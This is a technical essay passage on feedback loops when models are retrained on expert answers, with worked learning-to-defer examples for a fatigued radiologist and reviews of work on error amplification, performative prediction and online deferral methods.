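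Bonuses had no detectable effect on scores. Four groups without advice received either no bonus or 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%, and their average scores were all between 88.6% and 90%. The result was the same when participants took a quiz to make sure they understood the bonus. But the researchers varied the bonus only for people without advice, so the experiment can't show whether money would make people check a model's solution more carefully.

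Sühr and colleagues also didn't run the loop. They trained all six models on optimal solutions, not participants' answers, and never retrained a model on an earlier group's answers. They later checked that models trained on participants' answers span a wide range of quality that includes the six they used. But a model trained on human answers may make the same kinds of mistakes people do, which the next group could find harder to notice. The 92% is therefore a projection from a single round, and retraining on real answers might settle at a lower figure.

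### Simulations of label feedback

The knapsack participants corrected most of the weakest model's errors, but clinicians in an earlier study let some errors through. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) asked 18 clinicians to mark medical terms in patients' notes and match each one to a standard vocabulary. When the system had already filled in some annotations, the clinicians fixed wrong vocabulary labels but accepted some passages they should have rejected. They also added fewer annotations of their own, although they said in exit surveys that they had been thorough. Such annotations are usually used to train models, so Levy and colleagues warned that a model could end up learning from its own output.

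*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulates many updates to a model that predicts which patients will die, using records of about 31,000 intensive-care patients. If the model wrongly predicts a death and the clinician trusts it, the patient may receive palliative care instead of treatment and die as a result. The hospital's records then show a correct prediction. In the simulation, each false alarm turns into a recorded death with a probability equal to the clinician's trust in the model.

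With full trust, the false positive rate (the share of survivors whom the model predicts will die) kept rising with successive updates. One type of model, a random forest, did worse when updated yearly than when left unchanged since 1997. Without the feedback, yearly updates were clearly better. Lower trust slowed the deterioration. Adam and colleagues also let clinicians' trust fall as the model's false positive rate rose, but this helped with only one of the two types of model they tried. With the random forest, the alarm threshold rose after each update. This reduced false alarms on the old data that determined clinicians' trust, so they trusted the model more.

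In a test with logistic regression, the model's false positive rate climbed from its initial 20%, while its AUROC, the usual performance measure, stayed level. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) named this process error amplification in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. They studied the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. Flexible neural networks deteriorated faster than logistic regression because they fit the false labels better. Updating more often did more harm only when the developers discarded old data. The crudest remedy, excluding every flagged patient from the next training set, was the most effective. Trying to identify the false labels worked less well, and on a small credit dataset none of the methods did better than chance.

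Label feedback can occur without people deferring to the model if the model labels some of the data itself. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considers a training set that grows each round by $m$ human-labelled and $k$ model-labelled examples. Suppose two thirds of the women in a set of photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors. If nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two, the most accurate classifier labels every woman a nurse. With four model labels for every human label, the share labelled as nurses in the training data rises from 67% towards 93%. A model that labelled a random two thirds as nurses would make more errors but leave the share unchanged.

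Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on this kind of amplification. Suppose each model is at most $\delta$ more biased than its training data. In the long run, only the fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the data that came from models carries any bias, so a model's bias $B$ can't exceed

$$B=\frac{k}{m+k}\,B+\delta,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad B=\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta.$$

If people label one example in ten, the bias can grow to at most ten times $\delta$. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, label feedback increased gender bias in a system that labels activities in images, and it increased toxicity and repetition in generated text. Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with a skewed mix of classes stayed fairly stable. Retraining made them more accurate overall but also more biased, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

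The human labels in this theory always come from the same distribution, so people don't react to the model. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) let people react. Applicants to a college improve their applications to suit last year's model, which then labels them for the next training set. More of them get a positive label, so the next model accepts more applicants. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises every year and, if human labels are scarce enough, eventually reaches 100%. In their experiments, the rate approached 100% on many datasets when there were five human labels per hundred model labels. Meanwhile, the proportion of applicants who are actually qualified can fall.

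More recent work also finds stable points that are wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a simulated recommender whose decisions raise or lower the probability of a positive outcome by 20%. The model starts out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps its predictions settle about 0.2 too high for one group of users and 0.2 too low for the other. The predictions match the recorded outcomes, which the recommendations have changed, but not the users' underlying interests.

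Evidence from a working hospital suggests the effect can be much weaker than in the worst-case simulations. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. If staff respond to a correct warning and the patient recovers, the record looks like a false alarm, as with the risk scores that Liley and colleagues analysed. Colacci and colleagues reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often this happens, and then simulated retraining. Each refit reduced AUROC by less than two percentage points, but the losses accumulated. Their labels are patient outcomes, so the study doesn't measure how quickly a model would learn doctors' mistaken diagnoses.

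### What changes under deferral

A deferral system can hide the model's prediction from the expert so that she can't copy it. For the deferred cases, this prevents the main way errors spread in these studies. In Sühr and colleagues' terms, the quality of her answers no longer depends on the quality of the advice. The policy can still affect the quality of her answers by changing her workload, her practice and the mix of cases she sees. When the system sends her a case, she may also guess that it is difficult.

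When the model keeps a case, the hospital may record the model's decision as a diagnosis and train on it. People then label only a fraction $q$ of the data, where $q$ is the share of cases deferred. Taori and Hashimoto's limit becomes $\delta/q$, or 20 points of bias when $\delta$ is two points and $q$ is 10%. This may be too optimistic, because their theory assumes that people label a random sample. A deferral system sends people the cases on which the model is unsure, so the model's confident mistakes never get a human label.

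If the developers discard the model's decisions and train only on the expert's answers, her answers define the truth and she always counts as right. The optimal rule then defers every case, unless the developers limit the share of cases deferred or add a penalty for using her time.

With a charge, the rule can still go badly wrong. There seems to be no published study of label feedback under deferral, but the tiring expert from the first worked example shows what could happen. She is right with probability $a(q)=0.95-0.3q$ on every case, and there are two possible diagnoses. If the more likely diagnosis is correct with probability $c$, she gives that diagnosis with probability

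$$s=a\,c+(1-a)(1-c).$$

A model trained on her answers learns $s$ instead of $c$. Suppose the developers count a consultation as a quarter of an error. The system then defers a case if the model's probability of disagreeing with her, $1-s$, is above 0.25. Since $c$ is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the deferral share is

$$q=\frac{0.5}{2a-1},$$

up to a maximum of 100%. The share now rises when her accuracy falls. As she tires, her random mistakes make her answers harder to predict, so the model becomes less confident and sends her even more cases.

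The developers again start with labels from the annotation study, where the expert was right 95% of the time. Later refits use the answers she gives under the current policy. These include her answers to a random sample of the cases assigned to the model, too few to affect her workload.

| Refits so far | Deferral share | Expert's accuracy in use | Team accuracy scored against her answers | True team accuracy |
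|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | 78.3% | 87.6% | 83.0% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 68.5% | 96.2% | 71.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |

After two refits, the expert decides every case and the policy never changes again. The team's measured accuracy is perfect, but its true accuracy is 10 points below what the original model achieved alone. If the developers had known the true diagnoses and used the same charge, retraining would have settled with 25% of cases deferred and a team accuracy of 82.8%.

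A cap on the deferral share would prevent this outcome, because the model still ranks the cases by difficulty correctly. It wouldn't help with mistakes that the expert makes consistently. If she always misreads a certain shadow as harmless, the model learns to classify it as harmless with high confidence. The system then classifies these films itself instead of deferring them to her, and her workload has no effect on the error.

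### Why agreement can't reveal the error

A team without true answers will probably judge its system by how often the model and the expert agree. Agreement measures how well the model predicts the expert, so it can be high even if she is often wrong. Two readers who are each right 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, agree on 90.5% of cases. A radiologist who is right only 65% of the time can agree just as often with a model that has learned most of her mistakes. Agreement would also rise if she began to copy the model.

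A trend in agreement doesn't show whether quality is improving either. In Sühr and colleagues' theory, the model and the people who use it become equally good as the system approaches a stable point, whether quality has been rising or falling. In the deferral example, measured accuracy rises every round while true accuracy falls.

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem if they have all seen the same output. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates people who repeat an AI's report without adding any evidence. The more confident the AI is, the more people repeat its report, and the repeats return to the AI as input. Training the AI to account for where each report came from reduced its errors after this feedback by 65% to 77% on average with one language model and by 79% to 91% with another. A hospital that counts three doctors' approval of a model's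 diagnosis as three independent opinions makes the same mistake as an AI without this training.

One way to detect copying is to ask for the expert's opinion before showing the prediction. Adam and colleagues (2022) recommend doing this for a random fraction of patients and asking again afterwards, to measure how far the model changes the clinician's mind. They also point out that a silent trial, in which the model runs but nobody sees its predictions, can't reveal error amplification. A deferral system that hides its predictions collects unaided opinions on every deferred case, but these don't show whether the expert is right.

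Only outcomes that don't depend on the expert's opinion can show that. Sühr and colleagues suggest confirming diagnoses through outside experts or patient follow-up, and training only on decisions that are probably correct. Even a small sample would help. In the deferral example, confirmed diagnoses for 100 randomly chosen cases would give an estimated team accuracy of 65%, give or take about 5 points, compared with 100% in the system's own records. Where people see the model's advice, the same kind of sample would show whether they improve on it or make it worse, and so whether the next refit is likely to help.

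*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) argues that people may learn to use AI advice better if the AI's confidence is aligned with their own, but its theory assumes that they always see the true answer, whatever they decide. Without true answers, a model trained on their decisions could align with them simply by learning their mistakes.

An outcome that nobody chose can still depend on the model's or the expert's decisions. The deaths in Adam and colleagues' simulations did occur in the simulated hospital, but the model's false alarms caused some of them. Reading a chest X-ray doesn't change the true diagnosis, but the hospital may order further tests only if someone already suspects a problem. An effusion that both the model and the radiologist miss may then never enter the records as an error.

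## What a deployed system can observe and correct

Developers who want to stop a cycle or escape a lock-in have to work with the data their own system produces. Those data contain the expert's answers only on deferred cases and only at the workload the current policy gives her.

### Answers that exist only for deferred cases

Missing answers can make an expert seem to react to the deferral policy when she does not. Suppose a radiologist's accuracy depends on how hard a case is but not on her workload. She is right on 70% of the cases where the model's confidence is 50%, and her accuracy rises linearly to 90% where the model's confidence is 100%. She is therefore more accurate than the model wherever its confidence is below 83.3%.

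The current policy defers to her only the cases where the model's confidence is below 60%. These are a fifth of the total, and she is right on 72% of them. If the developers treat 72% as her accuracy on every case, they raise the threshold to 72%. The newly deferred cases are easier, so her measured accuracy rises to 74.4%, and the threshold settles at 75% after further refits. She reads every film exactly as before, but the records show her accuracy rising as she receives more cases, which looks like the effect of practice. The final policy still withholds cases that she would read better than the model. A deferral network that estimates her accuracy case by case avoids relying on a single average, but it has to extrapolate for cases above the threshold.

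The problem is worse when the system stops deferring altogether. The expert who tires quickly still receives no cases after she recovers, because there are no new answers with which to update the 50% accuracy measured when she was overloaded.

More frequent updates don't help if they use the same data. When the model decides a case itself, the recurrent version of Mou and colleagues' EDA-L2D reuses the expert's last checked result. If her last answer before the system stopped deferring was wrong, the network keeps receiving "wrong" as input, however long she rests.

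A system can stop consulting an expert even if she was never overloaded. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* describes a weather model that follows temperature changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts become useful once the system has learned to subtract the bias. Until then they look poor, so the system may stop querying the model and never gather the data it needs to learn the correction.

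### Deferring some cases at random

The most direct remedy is to send the expert a small random sample of the cases that the model would otherwise keep. In the example of the radiologist with the threshold at 60%, if the hospital has 10,000 cases a quarter, the model keeps 8,000, and a 2% sample of those provides 160 answers. She is right on about 82% of these, give or take 3 points, so the developers can see that 72% was too low for the easier cases. Finding the exact confidence at which the model becomes more accurate than she is would take more data.

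At the stable policy for the first tiring expert, collecting these answers by sending her an extra 2% of the kept cases lowers team accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. Some of this loss occurs because the model was more accurate on those cases, and the hospital can avoid it by recording her answer but using the model's. More than half comes from the extra work, which makes her slightly less accurate on everything else she reads.

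Random deferral lets developers measure how well the expert does on other cases, but only at her current workload, so it can make the team less accurate. Suppose the developers who are stuck at 0% deferral start deferring 2% of cases at random to the expert who tires quickly. With so few cases, she is right on 93.8% of them. The next refit therefore sends her about 88% of all cases, she falls back to guessing, and the refit after that leaves her with only the random 2%. This ends the lock-in but restarts the cycle, and average team accuracy drops from 75% to about 65.5%.

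When an expert has lost her skill through lack of practice, a 2% sample is no more helpful than an annotation study, because both show that she now guesses.

### Learning while routing

Online deferral methods update the policy after every case instead of once a quarter. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studies this with bandit feedback, so the system observes only the result of the action it took. Each case arrives with a list of available experts. The system either gives a diagnosis itself or defers to one of the experts, and then observes whether the diagnosis was right.

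Most of the time the system follows its current rule. With probability $\gamma_t$ it chooses at random among all available actions, where $t$ counts the cases so far and

$$\gamma_t=\min\big\{\tfrac12,\ t^{-1/3}\big\}.$$

The update weights each observed result by one over the probability of the action that produced it. Results from rarely tried actions therefore count for more, and on average the update is the same as with complete data.

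Some of the random actions are diagnoses, which would be hard to accept in a hospital. With two possible diagnoses and one expert, a third of the random choices give the patient the wrong diagnosis. Over a million cases, the system would make about 15,000 random choices, and about 5,000 of them would give a patient the wrong diagnosis. A hospital that eventually confirms every diagnosis can check the model's answers without random diagnoses, so it would need to randomize only between the model and the expert.

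The method's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. For linear scoring rules, and under technical conditions on the training loss, expected regret after $T$ cases grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$. The bound on average regret per case therefore shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

The bound improves to order $\sqrt T$ under a further condition, but that condition rules out useful experts. It gives each diagnosis a weight equal to its probability, gives each expert a weight of one minus her expected cost, and requires one action to have nearly all of the total weight. The diagnosis weights add up to 1, so if a radiologist who charges nothing is right 85% of the time, her weight is 0.85 and no action can have more than $1/1.85$, or 54%, of the total. The paper presents the condition as a theoretical low-noise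 case and doesn't claim that its experiments meet it.

In one of those experiments, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four topics with the help of three simulated experts. Each expert knew two topics and guessed on the rest. Both their availability and the topics they knew changed during the run. The system kept picking experts who were accurate on the stories it sent them, and its accuracy rose during these changes.

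However, the theory fixes the sequence of cases, costs and available experts in advance. An expert's accuracy may change in any way over time but can't depend on what the system does. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* explicitly makes a similar assumption, that buying an answer doesn't change the answers, "as when a forecast does not affect the weather".

That paper's remedy for premature rejection is to add a bonus for experts whose value is still uncertain, so that the system keeps querying them until it has good evidence. The paper proves regret of order $\sqrt T\log T$. This remedy could fail if experts react to the system. After thousands of answers from an overloaded radiologist, the system would have little uncertainty left in its estimate that she guesses, so her bonus would be small even if her workload had since changed. If the system gradually discounted old answers, its uncertainty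 would grow and it would eventually query her again, but she would look excellent at a low workload and the cycle could resume.

A budget offers some protection. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), earlier work by Reid and colleagues treats deferral to a single expert as a choice between two actions under a fixed total budget, so standard algorithms for budgeted bandit problems apply. If the budget also spreads the deferrals evenly over time, it prevents the jump to 88%, but the developers would still have to know what limit to set.

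Even an online method with no regret at all in the ordinary sense could stop at the first tiring expert's stable policy, although the optimal policy would prevent 13 more errors per 1,000 cases. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, define a regret that includes this loss:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,PR(\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}PR(\theta)\Big).$$

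Regret compares each deployed model $\theta_t$ with the performatively optimal one, each evaluated on the data it would produce. A method that settles on a stable but suboptimal model adds the same regret every round after that.

### Moving part of the way

If the aim is only to stop a cycle, the developers can move part of the way towards each refit. Let $G(q)$ be the share that a full refit would choose after share $q$. A partial step deploys

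$$q_{t+1}=(1-\eta)\,q_t+\eta\,G(q_t),$$

where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. If a full refit multiplies a small distance from the stable share by $m$, a partial step multiplies it by $1-\eta+\eta m$. An overshoot makes $m$ negative, and the term $1-\eta$ offsets it.

The expert who rations her effort has $m=-1$, so a half step has a factor of zero near the stable share. From 90%, a full refit would go to 30%, and the hospital moves only to 60%. The next refit asks for 45%, and it moves to 52.5%. One more half step brings it to 52.0%. (The formula is $\tfrac12(q+0.27/q)$, which is the ancient method for computing the square root of 0.27.)

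| Expert | Factor, full refits | Factor, half steps | Shares after 90%, with half steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tiring expert | −0.6 | 0.2 | 63.0%, 57.6%, 56.5% |
| Rations her effort | −1 | 0 | 60.0%, 52.5%, 52.0% |
| Tires quickly | −1.2 | −0.1 | 45.0%, 40.5%, 41.0% |

Half steps also keep the share of cases sent to the expert who tires quickly above 0%, so the developers can always observe her accuracy. They don't need to know how strongly she reacts if they choose a small enough step size $\eta$. When her accuracy falls with workload, there is always some positive $\eta$ for which a policy that starts near a fixed point settles there.

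When practice makes the expert better, no step size stops the share of cases deferred from moving away from the middle stable policy. In the practice example, that policy has $m=1.6$, and a half step lowers the factor only to 1.3. A hospital that starts below one third still ends up deferring nothing, but the change is slower, so it has more time to notice.

Partial steps also do not change which policy retraining settles on. For the expert who rations her effort, they reach the stable policy, where the team is right on 81.8% of cases, rather than the optimal one, where it is right on 86.3%. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) shows both problems in a variant of the earlier counterexample with a linear loss. Full retraining still jumps between $-1$ and $1$. Small gradient steps on the current data can settle at a stable point, but that point is twice as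 far from zero as the optimum.

In another of their examples, a shop sets prices for five goods, and demand for each falls as its price rises. If the shop treats last month's demand as fixed, a higher price always seems to bring in more revenue. Retraining therefore puts every price at the maximum and leaves it there, although lower prices would earn more. The shop has to learn how demand responds to price, because smaller price changes wouldn't correct this mistake.

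### Estimating how accuracy responds

A hospital needs the same kind of information about its radiologist. In the formula for the effect of a slightly higher deferral share, $T'(q)=a(q)-\frac{1+q}{2}+q\,a'(q)$, the developers lack only $a'(q)$, the slope of her accuracy. They can estimate it by running two shares, $q_1$ and $q_2$, and comparing the results:

$$\hat a'=\frac{\hat a(q_2)-\hat a(q_1)}{q_2-q_1}.$$

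The first tiring expert is 80% accurate at a share of 50% and 77% accurate at 60%, so perfect measurement would give a slope of $-0.3$. With 400 checked answers at each share, the standard error of the slope is 0.29, almost as large as the slope. Using shares of 35% and 75% reduces it to 0.07, because about the same sampling error is divided by a gap between shares that is four times as large. Getting that precision from shares 10 points apart would take about 6,400 checked answers at each.

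A larger difference is not always better. Izzo and colleagues prove a bound that shows the trade-off. If each measurement is off by at most $\delta$, the slope of the response changes by at most $M$ per unit of policy, and the two policies are $\Delta$ apart, the error in the slope is at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{\Delta}+\frac{M\Delta}{2}.$$

The first term, noise, shrinks as the policies move farther apart, while the second, bias, grows because a straight line between distant points can miss the curve connecting them. The bound is lowest at $\Delta=2\sqrt{\delta/M}$. For the expert who rations her effort, with the share raised from 52% and errors of up to 2 percentage points, the best difference is about 20 points. The estimate could still be off by 0.39 when the true slope is $-0.5$.

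Developers whose policy has been swinging may already have the data to estimate the slope, because the swings that look like a failure of retraining provide the variation the estimate needs. A policy that has settled provides no such variation. With the first tiring expert, the first two rounds of full retraining, at shares of 90% and 36%, give a slope of $-0.3$. Developers who assume a straight line can then calculate the optimal share of 40.9% and skip the remaining refits.

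*Adjusting Pretrained Backbones for Performativity* (Demirel, Kong and colleagues, 2024) uses retraining histories in this way for image and text classifiers. In its simulations, the deployed model changes how common each class is in the next round. A small added network learns to predict the new class proportions from a summary of the current model and adjusts the main classifier before deployment. A few rounds of ordinary retraining gave the network enough data to substantially reduce the losses from these shifts.

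The approach works with little data because the main classifier is already trained and the developers know which summary matters. Demirel and colleagues warn that collecting data under many different models can be prohibitively expensive. For a tiring expert, the summary could be the deferral share, but for the participants who classified galaxies, it would also have to include the mix of classes.

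But a retraining history can mix the effect of the share with the effects of other changes. If the hospital cut the share in the same quarter that it bought better scanners, the developers would credit the lighter workload with the whole improvement. Randomly assigning the shares to different weeks or radiologists would give a cleaner estimate, as long as the radiologists' accuracy adjusts within the assigned period.

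### Searching for the optimum

Izzo and colleagues turn the slope estimate into a training method, performative gradient descent. It starts with a few ordinary gradient steps, which yield several policies and the data each produced. Each later update adds the usual part of the gradient, which treats the data as fixed, and a part for the shift in the data, which the method estimates by comparing recent deployments. For a deferral share, these are the two parts of $T'(q)$.

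Suppose the developers start at the first tiring expert's stable policy with a good slope estimate, and change the share by half of $T'(q)$ each time. The share falls from 56.3% to 47.8%, then 44.0%, then 42.3%, and approaches the optimal 40.9%.

The method can also move towards the best policy from some starting points where retraining does not. In the practice example, a refit raises the expert's share only if it is already above one third. When the developers account for the improvement that extra cases bring, $T'(q)$ is positive at every share above 12.5%, so gradient steps from there lead towards the best policy. Below 12.5%, she guesses, and small changes in her workload do not affect her accuracy, so the gradient points towards deferring nothing.

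Izzo and colleagues assume that the developers know the general form of the data distribution and that the performative risk is convex. The first assumption is easy to meet when each answer is either right or wrong. Convexity fails in the practice example, which is why the starting point matters there. The proof also requires a response without kinks. When the expert rations her effort, her accuracy starts to fall at the optimal share of 30%. The slope of her accuracy jumps there from 0 to $-1.5$, so steps of a fixed size would move back and forth across the optimum.

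The method needs at least as many past deployments as adjustable parameters, which is feasible for a few thresholds but not for a neural network. Izzo and colleagues tested it only on simulated reactions. On a spam filter, it reduced the loss by about 9% compared with gradient steps that ignored the reaction, while full retraining oscillated between two worse filters.

Jagadeesan and colleagues avoid the convexity assumption by ruling out bad policies instead of following a gradient. After deploying $\theta$, the developers can calculate how any other model $\theta'$ would have done on the same data. If the data can shift by at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of policy, and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of data, then

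$$\big|PR(\theta')-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta',D(\theta))\big|\le L\,\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

Deploying one model therefore lets the developers put an upper bound on how well every other model could perform. The algorithm discards a model once its best possible result is worse than one they already know they can achieve.

This could work for deferral with the first tiring expert at her stable policy, where the team is right on 82.9% of cases. Suppose the developers know that her accuracy never rises with workload, a condition added to the method here, and that it falls by at most 4 points for every 10-point increase in her share of cases. At a share of 20%, she could be right at most 92.6% of the time and the team at most 82.5%. That is below the current 82.9%, so the developers can discard that share without trying it. The same reasoning rules out every share below 21.6% or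 above 56.3%.

They next try 40%, where the team is right on 84.2% of cases. Together the two trials rule out shares below 35.4% and above 49.0%. With real data the remaining range would be wider, because 400 answers per trial give an error of about one percentage point in team accuracy, almost as large as the difference between the stable and optimal policies.

The result depends on the assumed limit. If the developers assumed that she loses at most half a point of accuracy for every 10 points of share, then after the first trial they would discard everything below 46.9%, including the optimum.

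Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, performative regret after $T$ deployments is at most of order

$$\sqrt T+T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}\,(L\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}}.$$

Here $d$ is at most the number of adjustable parameters, and can be smaller if few models are close to optimal. If nobody reacts, $\varepsilon$ is zero and only the first term remains. Otherwise, halving the second term's contribution per deployment takes eight times as many deployments when $d=1$ and 4,096 times as many when $d=10$. If the data shift linearly with the model, a different algorithm reduces the growth in $T$ to $\sqrt T$.

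To calculate how another policy would have done, this method also requires the expert's answers on every case that policy would defer, but the current system has answers only for the cases it deferred. The worked example avoids this problem because the expert is equally accurate on all cases. A real system would also have to defer some cases at random, and the bounds would have to allow for the small number of answers this provides.

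### What the measurements cost

Trying different shares causes errors that the current policy would have avoided. Suppose the developers test shares of 35% and 75% with the first tiring expert and collect 400 answers at each, which takes about 1,700 cases. Compared with the stable policy, the team makes about 27 more errors at 75% and about 13 fewer at 35%, a net increase of about 14. Moving to the optimal share then prevents 13 errors per 1,000 cases, which offsets the trial's extra errors after roughly another 1,100 cases.

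A team that suspects fatigue can reduce the extra errors from testing by trying only lower shares. Comparing 35% with the current 56.3% causes none in this example, though it makes the slope estimate less precise. But if the expert needs practice, lower shares are the harmful ones.

Slow adaptation is harder to deal with. Suppose the same expert moves only 30% of the way to her new accuracy each quarter. A trial that changes her share for only one quarter would measure a slope of $-0.09$ instead of $-0.3$. Developers who trust that estimate would reduce her share only to 50.6%, and long-run team accuracy would reach 83.7%, compared with 84.2% at the optimum. A year-long trial would measure about 75% of the effect.

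A short trial can be wrong about the direction of an expert's reaction. Extra cases might tire a radiologist within days but improve her skill only over months, so a two-week trial would show the fatigue and miss the learning. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends performative gradient descent to populations that take time to adapt. The paper proves that the extended method converges, and the method substantially outperformed earlier ones in its experiments. But a hospital would need records over several changes of policy to estimate both the size and the speed of the reaction.

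The hospital also has to monitor its experts closely, because estimating how one radiologist responds requires a record of how often she is wrong at each workload. Pooling data from the whole department is less intrusive, but if some radiologists tire quickly and others don't tire at all, the developers could rely on the average and set a share that suits neither group.

More intrusive monitoring would partly solve the problem of missing answers. Mou and colleagues suggest that a deferral system could use biomarkers of the expert's current state, and they cite work that measures fatigue from electrical brain activity. With such a signal, the system could detect that a radiologist has recovered without sending her any cases. The monitoring would also give her employer a continuous record of her alertness, so she may have good reason to refuse it.

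Monitoring can change the response it is meant to measure. A radiologist who expects errors at high workloads to count against her may read with unusual care during a trial, and the developers would then underestimate how much her accuracy normally falls. If she wants a lighter workload, she has an incentive to read less carefully. Changes in pay during the trial would also affect her effort. The developers can guard against some of these effects by continuing to measure her accuracy after the trial, when her new share of cases has become routine.
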